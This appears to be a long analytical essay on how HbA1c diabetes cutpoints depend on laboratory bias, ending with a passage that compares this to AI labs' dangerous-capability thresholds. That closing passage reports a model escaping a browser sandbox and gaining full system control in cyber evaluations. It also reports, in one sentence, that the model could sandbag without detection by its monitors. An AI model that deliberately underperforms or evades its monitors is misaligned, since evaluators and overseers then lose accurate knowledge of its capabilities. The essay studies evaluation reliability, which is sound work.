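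Researchers have continued to dispute the HbA1c cutpoint. *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes based on prevalence of retinopathy* cites a French study that followed people over time and found that 6.0% was the best cutpoint for predicting new retinopathy. It also cites an analysis of three populations in which retinopathy rose continuously with fasting glucose, with no clear threshold. On that evidence, fasting glucose, the older test, had no firmer natural cutpoint than HbA1c.

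### Was standardization decisive?

Glucose was the accepted diagnostic test even though its assays also had faults. The International Expert Committee cites an analysis in which 41% of laboratories' glucose instruments had a significant bias that could misclassify 12% of patients. If every diagnostic test needed close agreement between laboratories, glucose should have been refused too.

The committee wrote that the accuracy and precision of HbA1c assays now "at least match" those of glucose assays, a comparison that could hold even if neither were very good. This was easier to argue in 2009 than in 1997 because HbA1c assays had improved and researchers had since measured how poor many glucose instruments were.

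Lawrence Phillips disputed the comparison at the 2011 federal meeting, saying that glucose results varied by only 2 to 3% between laboratories and that HbA1c results varied much more. Both accounts could be right, because a 3% bias at the fasting cutpoint of 126 mg/dL is about 4 mg/dL, which is small but enough to misclassify people whose level is close to the cutpoint.

Comparing percentage biases also makes HbA1c assays look more accurate relative to glucose assays than they are, because an HbA1c assay needs a smaller percentage bias to match a glucose assay. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chang Villacreses, Karnchanasorn and colleagues, 2021) cites a difference of about 35 mg/dL in average glucose for each percentage point of HbA1c. At the cutpoint of 6.5%, a 3% bias is about 0.2 points, which is equivalent to about 7 mg/dL of glucose. Average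 glucose at that cutpoint is about 140 mg/dL, so a 3% error in HbA1c is equivalent to a 5% error in glucose.

Standardization was nonetheless almost necessary for accepting HbA1c. A biased glucose instrument still measures glucose and reports it in the usual units, so a doctor can apply the 126 mg/dL cutpoint to its results and be roughly right. But in 1997, HbA1c methods did not all measure the same substance, and a cutpoint of 6.5% would have been meaningless for several of them.

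The committee refused HbA1c again in 2003, even though it agreed by then that American assays were standardized. Standardization was therefore not sufficient, and something else must have changed by 2009. The International Expert Committee also listed better evidence on retinopathy, more stable samples and convenience as advantages.

The retinopathy evidence had grown the most. In 1997 the committee had three surveys covering about 4,800 people, and DETECT-2 had almost six times as many. The earlier surveys had already shown eye damage rising with both HbA1c and glucose. DETECT-2 added a specific HbA1c cutpoint and showed that it held across several populations. In *A1c* (2010), a report in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today, one expert said that data linking HbA1c levels to a diagnosis had been missing before. Standardization also helped, because combining HbA1c results from nine countries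 makes little sense unless they are on a common scale.

HbA1c is more stable than glucose after blood is drawn. This advantage was not new in 2009, but a fair comparison of the two tests has to include it. HbA1c keeps for at least a week in a refrigerator, whereas blood cells go on consuming glucose in the tube. Even with a preservative, the glucose level can fall by 3 to 10 mg/dL in one to four hours at room temperature. Someone with a true fasting level of 130 mg/dL could then get a result of 120 to 127, and would probably be told it was below the diabetic range. Because the error is always in the same direction, it acts as a bias, and calibrating the instrument doesn't remove it.

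HbA1c also varies less from day to day within one person than glucose does. The International Expert Committee puts this variation at less than 2% for HbA1c and 12 to 15% for fasting glucose. A study of 685 Americans that Saudek and colleagues describe found a smaller difference, with coefficients of variation of 3.6% for HbA1c, 5.7% for fasting glucose and 16.7% for two-hour glucose. The practical benefit is moderate. Elizabeth Selvin, an epidemiologist, told the federal meeting that 80% of people with an HbA1c above 6.5% were above it again on a second test, compared with 70% for the fasting glucose cutpoint.

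HbA1c had always been the more convenient test, but the decision changed only once experts knew more about how doctors tested for diabetes. In one large health system, 95% of the tests that could have screened for diabetes measured glucose at a random time of day, the least sensitive option. Only 3% measured fasting glucose, the test on which the official criteria relied.

Doctors were also already using HbA1c to screen for and diagnose diabetes. In a 2005 survey of 258 physicians at a professional meeting, 49% said they used it for screening and 58% for diagnosis. These were volunteers at one conference, but doctors using a hospital laboratory in Boston were probably screening with HbA1c too, because a third of the laboratory's results were below 6%, too low for most people with known diabetes. Without an official cutpoint, each doctor had to decide which results meant diabetes. Continuing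 to refuse HbA1c would not have stopped doctors from diagnosing with it, just as withholding the cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL in the 1980s would not have stopped them from treating cholesterol by their own numbers.

The timing therefore fits a combination of causes. Standardization, largely complete in the United States by 2003, removed the objection that a single cutpoint could not apply everywhere. DETECT-2 then supplied a cutpoint, while closer study of glucose testing weakened the case for preferring it. WHO's decisions depended more directly on standardization. WHO cited measurement accuracy when it refused HbA1c for diagnosis in 2005, and it required standardized assays when it accepted the test in 2011.

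### Laboratories that agree and tests that do not

The main objection to the 6.5% criterion is that agreement between laboratories does not guarantee agreement between tests. Two laboratories that measure HbA1c perfectly will report the same value for a patient, but a perfect glucose test may still lead to a different diagnosis.

Chang Villacreses and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 10,416 adults from the 2005–2016 rounds of NHANES, none of whom had a diagnosis of diabetes, and compared HbA1c with the fasting and two-hour glucose tests. People counted as diabetic by glucose if either glucose test was at or above its cutpoint. Weighted to represent the American population, their results work out as follows for every 10,000 adults:

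| | HbA1c 6.5% or above | HbA1c below 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic by glucose | 148 | 422 |
| Not diabetic by glucose | 27 | 9,403 |

HbA1c found 26% of the people who were diabetic by glucose. Poor laboratory work is unlikely to explain why it missed the rest. NGSP reviewers concluded that the survey's HbA1c laboratories had met NGSP criteria for bias and precision from 1999 to 2010, according to *Comparison of the Current Diagnostic Criterion of HbA1c with Fasting and 2-Hour Plasma Glucose Concentration*.

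*Comparison of A1C and Fasting Glucose Criteria to Diagnose Diabetes Among U.S. Adults* (Carson, Reynolds and colleagues, 2010) reports that HbA1c and fasting glucose classify 97.7% of American adults the same way. Overall agreement reveals little about a test for an uncommon condition, because it can be high even when the detection rate is only 26%. In the table, the two methods agree on 9,551 of the 10,000 adults, or about 96%, but nearly all of these are people without diabetes by either method.

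Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between people. Robert Cohen, another speaker at the federal meeting, showed that among people with an average glucose of 150 mg/dL, HbA1c ranged from 5.9% to 7.5%. That 1.6-point range is eight times the 0.2 points that a 3% laboratory bias would add. Red blood cells live longer in some people, which gives them more time to collect glucose, and the amount of glucose that enters the cells may also differ. In two clinical trials, African American participants had HbA1c levels 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than white participants, for unclear reasons. Standardization cannot remove this variation, because the laboratories are measuring HbA1c correctly.

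Defenders of the criterion can reply that glucose is not a single standard either. The figures from Chang Villacreses and colleagues imply that only about a third of the people who were diabetic by glucose were above both glucose cutpoints. The rest were above only one, so the glucose tests disagreed about them. This group made up 81% of the people HbA1c missed, whereas 79% of the people it found were above both cutpoints.

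A better way to compare the tests is by how well they detect the harm doctors want to prevent. In DETECT-2, the best HbA1c cutpoint correctly identified 86% of people with retinopathy and 86% of those without it. The figures were 82% and 81% for fasting glucose, and 83% and 83% for two-hour glucose. By this standard, HbA1c did at least as well as either glucose test. WHO was more cautious and considered it unknown which test better predicts damage to small blood vessels. Most of the studies measured glucose and eye damage at the same time and did not follow healthy people until damage appeared.

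Chang Villacreses and colleagues also found that self-reported retinopathy rose from 11.5% to 18.3% at an HbA1c of 6.5%, and took this as support for the cutpoint. The support is fairly weak because the people in that analysis already knew they had diabetes, and many would have been on treatment that lowered their HbA1c.

In reply, the American Diabetes Association accepted that if everyone were screened, HbA1c would find a third fewer cases than fasting glucose, but it expected more people to take a test that did not require fasting. To find as many cases with HbA1c, doctors would have to test 50% more people, which seems achievable given how rarely they ordered fasting tests. The two glucose tests combined find 570 people per 10,000 and HbA1c finds 175, so doctors would have to test more than three times as many people with HbA1c to match them.

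Lowering the cutpoint would bring HbA1c closer to the glucose criteria. In the NHANES data, a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL corresponds on average to an HbA1c of 6.0%, which Chang Villacreses and colleagues suggest as an alternative cutpoint. A 6.0% cutpoint would identify more than half of the glucose-defined cases in most groups, but among African Americans only about one in five people above it would have diabetes by the glucose criteria.

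## How many people does the remaining HbA1c bias misdiagnose?

When committees adopted the 6.5% cutpoint, HbA1c methods already shared one scale, but individual laboratories' results were still slightly too high or too low. Even a small bias can change the number of diagnoses by a large fraction, because many more people have levels just below the cutpoint than have undiagnosed diabetes.

Denmark adopted HbA1c for diagnosis in March 2012. Nielsen and Petersen (2014), in *Changing from glucose to HbA1c for diabetes diagnosis*, examined how the change would affect the number of cases. They randomly selected 4,239 people aged 25 to 75 without known diabetes from one Danish county. On a single test, 3.6% were diabetic by fasting glucose and 1.9% by HbA1c.

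False alarms from the glucose test account for some of that gap. Nielsen and Petersen put the predictive value of one high result (the chance that it is correct) at 91% for HbA1c and 66% for fasting glucose. Counting only correct results leaves about 1.7% for HbA1c and 2.4% for glucose, so the gap shrinks from almost half to about a quarter.

They then simulated different amounts of laboratory error. With no bias, raising the assay's CV from 2.7% to 3.7% increased the number of HbA1c cases by 90%. Westgard, in *HbA1c*, quotes a conference poster by the same group that adds a figure for bias, an increase of 40% when results run 5% high. Applied to the 1.9%, these increases give:

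| Test and laboratory error | Diagnosed on one test |
|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | 3.6% |
| HbA1c, no bias, CV of 2.7% | 1.9% |
| HbA1c, bias of +5% | about 2.7% |
| HbA1c, no bias, CV of 3.7% | about 3.6% |

### The steep part of the distribution

The American survey figures that Saudek's panel used allow a rough estimate for other biases. At a cutpoint of 6.5%, HbA1c found about 43.5% of the people who were diabetic by fasting glucose and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest. In a population where 3.6% are diabetic by fasting glucose, as in Denmark, the share at or above 6.5% would be

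(0.435 × 3.6%) + (0.004 × 96.4%) ≈ 1.95%

This is very close to the 1.9% that Nielsen and Petersen found, so the American figures seem a fair stand-in for the Danish distribution. The same calculation puts about 4.8% of people at 6.1% or above and about 1% at 7.0% or above. Interpolating between these points gives the effect of a steady bias:

| Bias | Effective cutpoint | Diagnosed per 10,000 adults |
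|---|---|---|
| −5% | 6.84% | 130 |
| −3% | 6.70% | 150 |
| None | 6.50% | 195 |
| +1% | 6.44% | 225 |
| +3% | 6.31% | 300 |
| +5% | 6.19% | 390 |

A bias of +3% increases diagnoses by about half. In the earlier cholesterol example, the same bias increased the number of people labelled high by only a quarter, although it reclassified more people in total. The cholesterol cutpoint of 240 mg/dL is fairly close to the average, and a fifth of the population was already above it. The HbA1c cutpoint is far out in the upper tail, where the number of people rises by about a quarter with each 0.1 percentage point step towards the average. An upward bias therefore adds more diagnoses than an equal downward bias removes.

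The poster's figure of 40% more cases for a +5% bias is lower than the doubling in this table. Units may explain part of the difference. Danish laboratories use a cutpoint of 48 mmol/mol, and 5% of that is about 0.2 percentage points on the NGSP scale. A bias of that size would add about 60% more cases in this table.

The 90% figure for scatter is harder to explain. In the American data, raising the CV from 2.7% to 3.7% would add less than a tenth to the number of cases. In the same year, Hyltoft Petersen, the second author of the Danish study, reached a different conclusion with Klee: requiring two high results removed most of the harm from scatter but not from bias, as in the Hyltoft Petersen model described earlier. Westgard reports that the two researchers wanted bias kept within about 1%, or 0.07 points at the cutpoint. The international chemistry federation's representative also told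 a meeting recorded by NGSP (2025) that bias matters more than imprecision when doctors use HbA1c for diagnosis. Laboratories should probably not base their priorities on the Danish ranking, which puts scatter ahead of bias.

### Four assays and the same 154 patients

Razi, Nasli Esfahani and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the different assays of HbA1c on diabetic patients monitoring*, measured HbA1c in blood from 154 patients in Iran on four commercial systems and treated one, the Bio-Rad D-10, as the reference. The table shows how many patients were at or above each cutpoint on the D-10 but below it on another assay.

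| Cutpoint | At or above on D-10 | Cobas Integra missed | NycoCard missed | DS5 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 117 | 5 (4%) | 20 (17%) | 32 (27%) |
| 7% | 102 | 7 (7%) | 27 (26%) | 34 (33%) |
| 8% | 63 | 6 (10%) | 32 (51%) | 29 (46%) |

The Cobas Integra's average was within 0.1 points of the D-10's. At the 6.5% cutpoint, it missed five patients and wrongly placed three others above it. The NycoCard and the DS5 averaged 0.7 and 0.9 points lower than the D-10, and nearly all their errors were misses. Yet all three assays correlated with the D-10 at about 0.94. The NycoCard was NGSP-certified, so certification had not prevented a large bias in use.

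All 154 patients already had type 2 diabetes, and doctors use these three cutpoints to judge how well treatment is working. A low reading might lead a doctor to leave a failing treatment unchanged, but would not remove the diagnosis. The study also provides little evidence about false diagnoses, because only 37 of the patients were below 6.5% on the D-10, whereas about 98% of people in the Danish sample were below 6.5%.

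Assays that read low could miss a larger share of people who have not yet been diagnosed, since those above the cutpoint tend to be closer to it. In the American figures, an assay that read 0.5 points low would miss nearly half of them. The D-10 is itself a routine commercial assay, so the comparison shows how far the four systems disagreed, but not which was right.

### How closely laboratories agree now

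*EurA1c* compared the results of ordinary laboratories, most of them in Europe. In 2016 and 2017, the EurA1c Trial Group sent blood from the same two pools to 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries, and these laboratories used methods from 24 manufacturers. About 70% of the laboratories received fresh blood, and the rest a freeze-dried version. Five reference laboratories had assigned the pools' true HbA1c values, 6.02% and 7.45%.

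On fresh blood, the average bias was only 0.02 points and the between-laboratory CV was 3.0%. The Trial Group estimated that one laboratory in 20 would report a result at least 0.46 points from the true value. That estimate excludes results more than 25% from the target. These made up about 1% of the total and mostly came from mixed-up samples or misplaced decimal points.

CVs for HbA1c depend on the units. The same fresh-blood results have a CV of 4.4% in mmol/mol, which is higher than in NGSP units because the NGSP scale adds a constant of about 2.15 to every result. The constant raises the mean but not the scatter, so the scatter is a smaller percentage of the mean. The CVs and percentage limits below are in NGSP units.

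Whyte and Heald (2025), in *Could continuous subcutaneous glucose sensors (CGMS) be repurposed to diagnose diabetes*, put the between-laboratory CV at about 3.5%, down from as much as 20% when the test was new. The sources they cite for this are from 2005 and 2018, and American laboratories now agree more closely. Rohlfing (2026), in *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data*, reports CVs of 2.5 to 2.7% across about 2,500 laboratories, down from about 4% in 2010. If the true value is 6.5%, a CV of 2.6% means that 95% of laboratories would report between about 6.2% and 6.8%. The target in the professional guideline is a CV below 2.5% and "ideally no measurable bias".

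One of the 2026 samples had a true value of 6.34%, just below the 6.5% cutpoint. The average of all laboratories was 6.33%, but individual methods differed. The last column shows estimates of how many laboratories using each method would have reported 6.5% or more, assuming results follow a bell curve.

| Method | Laboratories | Average result | At 6.5% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosoh G8 | 205 | 6.55% | 67% |
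| Beckman AU Advanced | 112 | 6.46% | 40% |
| Roche cobas c500 | 536 | 6.36% | 15% |
| Abbott Alinity | 310 | 6.35% | 5% |
| Vitros | 190 | 6.17% | 1% |

A person with this blood would probably test in the diabetic range at a laboratory with a Tosoh G8, but almost certainly not at one with a Vitros.

The EurA1c Trial Group concluded that most of the remaining error came from variation between laboratories rather than from bias, by which it meant the average error of a whole country or manufacturer. But if one laboratory reads 0.2 points high month after month, its patients get biased results, even though the error counts as variation between laboratories in a survey.

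To estimate the size of these individual biases, suppose that each laboratory's own scatter has a CV of 1.5%, the most the guideline allows. Subtracting this from the 2026 figure by the sum of squares leaves

√(2.6² − 1.5²) ≈ 2.1%

or about 0.14 points at the cutpoint. If laboratories' biases follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, about one laboratory in seven is more than 0.2 points off. Applied to the distribution used above, these biases would wrongly put about 30 of every 10,000 adults in the diabetic range and miss about a dozen. For comparison, about 195 truly belong there.

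Whyte and Heald warn that even a small bias could move "potentially millions of people" between categories. If about 40 in every 10,000 people tested are misclassified at the diabetes cutpoint, 250 million tests would misclassify a million people. The rate could be much higher if one manufacturer's bias affected many laboratories in the same direction, and such biases are still large in some surveys. Lorde and colleagues report that in the 2021 round of EurA1c, manufacturers' average biases on freeze-dried samples ranged from −7.2 to +5.0 mmol/mol, or about −0.7 to +0.5 percentage points, though the range was smaller on fresh blood.

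### What the official limits allow

The American Diabetes Association currently says the HbA1c test "should be performed using a method that is certified by the NGSP" (quoted by Rohlfing). Genzen writes in CAP Today that certification requires a manufacturer's results to be within 5% of the reference on 36 of 40 specimens. The manufacturer tests these specimens at its own site under the best conditions, with one instrument and one batch of reagents, so a hospital's results may be less accurate.

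Other limits apply to laboratories. CAP narrowed its limit from 15% in 2007 to 6% by 2014. In 2019 the US government proposed a federal limit of 10%, and almost all of the 107 comments objected that this was too loose. Officials worried that a tighter limit would reduce access to testing, and settled on 8% from January 2025. Laboratories accredited by CAP in its main survey must still meet 6% (NGSP, 2026). The federal rule tightened standards elsewhere, since one survey provider had allowed 20%, according to Medical Lab Management's *A Primer on 2024 CAP Chemistry Standards*.

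The next table converts each limit into HbA1c points at the cutpoint. Its last column gives the true values for which a result within that limit could fall on either side of 6.5%.

| Limit | Allowed error at 6.5% | True values in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| NGSP certification, 5% | 0.33 points | 6.2–6.8% |
| CAP accreditation, 6% | 0.39 points | 6.1–6.9% |
| EurA1c criterion, 5 mmol/mol | 0.46 points | 6.0–7.0% |
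| US federal rule, 8% | 0.52 points | 6.0–7.1% |
| One US provider before 2025, 20% | 1.3 points | 5.4–8.1% |

In the population used above, about 500 of every 10,000 adults have levels so close to the cutpoint that a laboratory could put them on the wrong side and still meet the federal limit. That is more than twice as many as are truly at or above the cutpoint. Most laboratories do much better than the limit requires. In the 2026 survey, 97 to 99% of results were within 6%. But a laboratory could read 0.4 points high on every sample and still pass the federal test every time. The EurA1c Trial Group considered its own criterion good enough for monitoring treatment but "questionable for diagnosis", and proposed about 0.3 points instead.

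### The English retests

In 2024 a bias of this kind affected hospitals across England. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, describes the fault in *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025). Some of these analysers read too high, which led to wrong diagnoses of diabetes or prediabetes. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust traced its own errors, which occurred between 1 July and 22 November 2024, to a problem with the manufacturer's supply of calibrator, the material that sets an analyser's scale.

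At least 55,000 people needed new tests, according to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*. The health service first counted 16 affected hospital trusts and later 18. Diagnoses of type 2 diabetes rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected. Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests* reports that the excess at the affected sites later disappeared, which supports a link to the flawed tests, but nobody has shown that all the extra diagnoses were false.

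Fewer than 10% of the health service's laboratories had the fault. If they did less than a tenth of the country's testing, a national excess of 4% means they produced at least 40% more diagnoses than expected. In the American figures used above, an upward bias of only about 0.15 points would produce an excess that large.

The analyser's design does not seem to have been the cause. In the 2026 American survey, 46 laboratories using the same model averaged 0.03 points below the true value on the sample at 6.34%. A method can therefore be accurate in one country but cause misdiagnoses in another because of a calibration fault.

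### What a second test catches

The diagnostic rules reduce the effect of some of the remaining error by requiring a second abnormal result for patients without symptoms. This mainly guards against random variation between measurements. Berg (2013) calculates in *HbA1c as a diagnostic tool in diabetes mellitus* that, if the laboratory has no bias, someone with a true level of 7.2% has a nearly 100% chance of two high results, so the rule rarely misses people well above the cutpoint.

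Westgard objected that repeating the test would double the number of tests, and noted that Medicare had paid for 24 million glucose tests in 2006. This overstates the cost, since only people with a high first result need a second test, and about one in 50 people in the Danish sample had one.

The other safeguard is the prediabetes category just below the cutpoint, which the American Diabetes Association sets at 5.7 to 6.4%. If a laboratory reads 0.3 points low, a patient with a true level of 6.6% gets a result of 6.3%. The doctor then records prediabetes and tests again later, instead of telling the patient they are healthy. WHO did not define such a category for HbA1c, so this protection depends on the country.

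The prediabetes category also adds a second cutpoint, at a level where more people's results fall. In the American figures, an upward bias of 0.1 points would wrongly move about 50 of every 10,000 adults into the diabetic range and about 500 into the prediabetic range. The consequences of being wrongly classed as prediabetic are milder, usually advice and monitoring.

Neither safeguard works well when both samples go to the same biased laboratory, as the earlier calculation on repeat testing showed. Using a second laboratory might not help either if it has the same bias. EurA1c found that eleven Austrian laboratories using the same Abbott test agreed closely with one another, with a CV of 1.8%, but read 0.53 points too low on average, which made their effective cutpoint about 7.0%. A patient at 6.8% could have gone to several of them and received much the same reassuring result each time.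 The Trial Group first suspected the freeze-dried samples, but a reference laboratory ran the Abbott test on both fresh and freeze-dried blood and found no difference. The Group then suspected a calibration problem with the test in Austria.

Treatment can also hide a false diagnosis. The BBC interviewed a patient in Hull who was diagnosed in October 2024 and later took the maximum dose of metformin, a drug that lowers blood glucose. When a new test in April 2025 showed no diabetes, the patient assumed the drug had worked. The patient learned later that month that the original results might have been wrong.

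BHRUT, a London trust, invited patients for a retest if their HbA1c results from a period affected by bias were between 48 and 55 mmol/mol (6.5 to 7.2%), unless they had already had a newer test (*SOP for Primary Care for managing patients affected by potentially unreliable HbA1c*, 2025). People above that range would presumably still have been diabetic after a correction.

Bias can also come from haemoglobin variants and bedside devices. ADLM's *Common diabetes test could miss the condition in people with sickle cell* (2026) discusses one such variant, sickle cell trait. In *Point-of-care HbA1c testing in a tertiary, university referral center*, a bedside device put six of ten people with newly found diabetes in the prediabetes range.

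A doctor can avoid the blind spot by confirming a high HbA1c with a glucose test, which the American rules allow, but the two tests disagree about some patients even when both laboratories are accurate. In the American survey data from Chang Villacreses and colleagues, about 15% of people with an HbA1c of 6.5% or more were below both glucose cutpoints. A normal glucose result would therefore leave the doctor unsure whether the HbA1c laboratory had made an error or the patient was one of these people. Sending another sample to a laboratory that uses a different manufacturer's HbA1c method would help the doctor find out.

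## Do dangerous-capability thresholds depend on which evaluator measures the model?

In 2026, HbA1c results from American laboratories had a between-laboratory CV of about 2.6%. Measurements of AI models can differ far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a reasoning test with one setup and 99.9% with another. Such a gap would matter for safety if a developer chose safeguards by comparing the score with a fixed number. AI developers rely on scores less directly than doctors rely on HbA1c, but scores still influence which models get stronger safeguards.

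### Thresholds written in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

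At the High level, OpenAI has to secure the model during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, protect it against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it also has to have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI still applied this framework in September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new version was coming.

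Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. None of the thresholds covers cyberattacks, including the hacking ability that OpenAI rates as Critical.

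Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Version 3.1, of April 2026, added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, a model at a Tracked level already triggers an assessment and some mitigation. The lower level works rather like the prediabetes category.

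### How scores enter the decision

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a test score at which a model crosses one of these thresholds. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides in advance which results would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. The framework calls these results "indicative thresholds" but does not list their values.

The results then go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which relies on "holistic judgment" as well as scores. It can recommend safeguards or ask for a deeper investigation by experts or outside evaluators. The company's leaders make the final decision. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. More testing may therefore correct a score that is too high, but a score that is too low can end the inquiry. The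 cholesterol screening programmes had the same weakness because they mainly followed up high readings.

Anthropic leaves more to judgement. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for strong arguments that their models are safe. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

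Anthropic's research threshold does contain numbers. Models can cross it by becoming able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also be crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms together improve ninefold in a normal year, so progress has doubled if two years' improvement, 81-fold (9 × 9), happens in one. OpenAI's Critical level for the same area also includes a speed, a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. These numbers describe AI's effect on research, which no test of a single model measures directly.

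In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a holistic assessment, which builds on early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable.

A medical equivalent of such a threshold would be a definition of diabetes as "enough glucose in the blood to damage the eyes", without a specified test or number. Doctors could all accept this definition but disagree about whether many patients have diabetes.

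### GPT-6 Astra and "hardened" targets

The rating of GPT-6 Astra shows how this can happen with a real threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

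Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

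*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the same model by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, but none in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that attackers could use the model to do meaningful harm to real systems, but that its observed abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

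The two evaluators set different tasks, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter description than "hardened", so their apparent disagreement about the word on which the threshold depends may not be real. In one FrontierCyber task, for instance, Astra found and exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox, so the attack could not show whether the model could escape it. OpenAI's positive result is stronger evidence than Irregular's negative one, because a single successful attack proves that the model can do it, whereas a failure may reflect the choice of task. Still, with only Irregular's results, the case for a Critical rating would have been much weaker.

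Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release while it strengthened safeguards. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the monitoring at about 20%.

### The same tasks with different tools

OpenAI and Irregular used different tasks, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the disagreement came from the setup. ARC-AGI-3 allows a cleaner comparison, although it does not test dangerous abilities. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

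ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave Astra the same games with two setups. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

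| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's features | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Extra spending does not explain the higher scores, since at maximum effort the run with OpenAI's features cost about $17,000, against $26,000 for the standard run. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

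The gap varies too much with reasoning effort for a single correction to convert one score into the other. A summary list can also hide the gap. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each release, 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for GPT-6.2, which followed in November 2026. The list does not show that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

### How long the model may work

Evaluators also limit how much work a model may do on each task, often by capping the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it reads and writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular tested how these caps affect results on hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

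AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. Five times the budget is about 2.3 doublings, so if the 8% is a fair guide to the change in the overall score, each doubling adds about

8 / 2.3 ≈ 3.5 points

On that estimate, two evaluators' scores would differ by ten points if one allowed the model seven or eight times as many tokens as the other. AISI's own budgets differ by more than that between experiments. It caps the model at 2.5 million tokens when estimating the length of tasks that models can handle, but allows up to 100 million in its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. Even at 100 million tokens, the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still rising when AISI stopped the test.

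AISI acknowledges that its low cap and simple tools understate what models can do. It keeps them because they make models comparable, and because without the cap success rates would be too high to calculate a result. These settings are reasonable for tracking progress, just as a doctor can track one patient's cholesterol using a laboratory whose results are always low, but they are a poor choice for deciding whether a model has reached a fixed threshold.

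Newer models also make better use of large token budgets than older ones. An evaluator that keeps the same cap for years will therefore underestimate models' full ability by a growing margin, especially for the models closest to a dangerous level. AISI warns that the effect could move a model across a threshold, and illustrates this with a success rate that rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. However, AISI has shown the effect only for hacking, and it cites results from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which suggest that some software tasks do not benefit in the same way.

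### Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, time and training. It requires a version of the model that attempts the task. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards. For capability tests, the company uses a version that almost never refuses. An outside evaluator with only the public version could get a much lower score, because the score would reflect the model's refusals as well as its ability.

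Developers can also make mistakes when they evaluate their own models. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the effect on the results was probably small.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later do with the model. Glucose loss in a blood tube also makes the measured level too low, but the size of that error is fairly well known, whereas nobody knows how much better a model would do with tools that don't exist yet.

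A model might also underperform on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it, in tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade them.

### Which tasks, and which version of them

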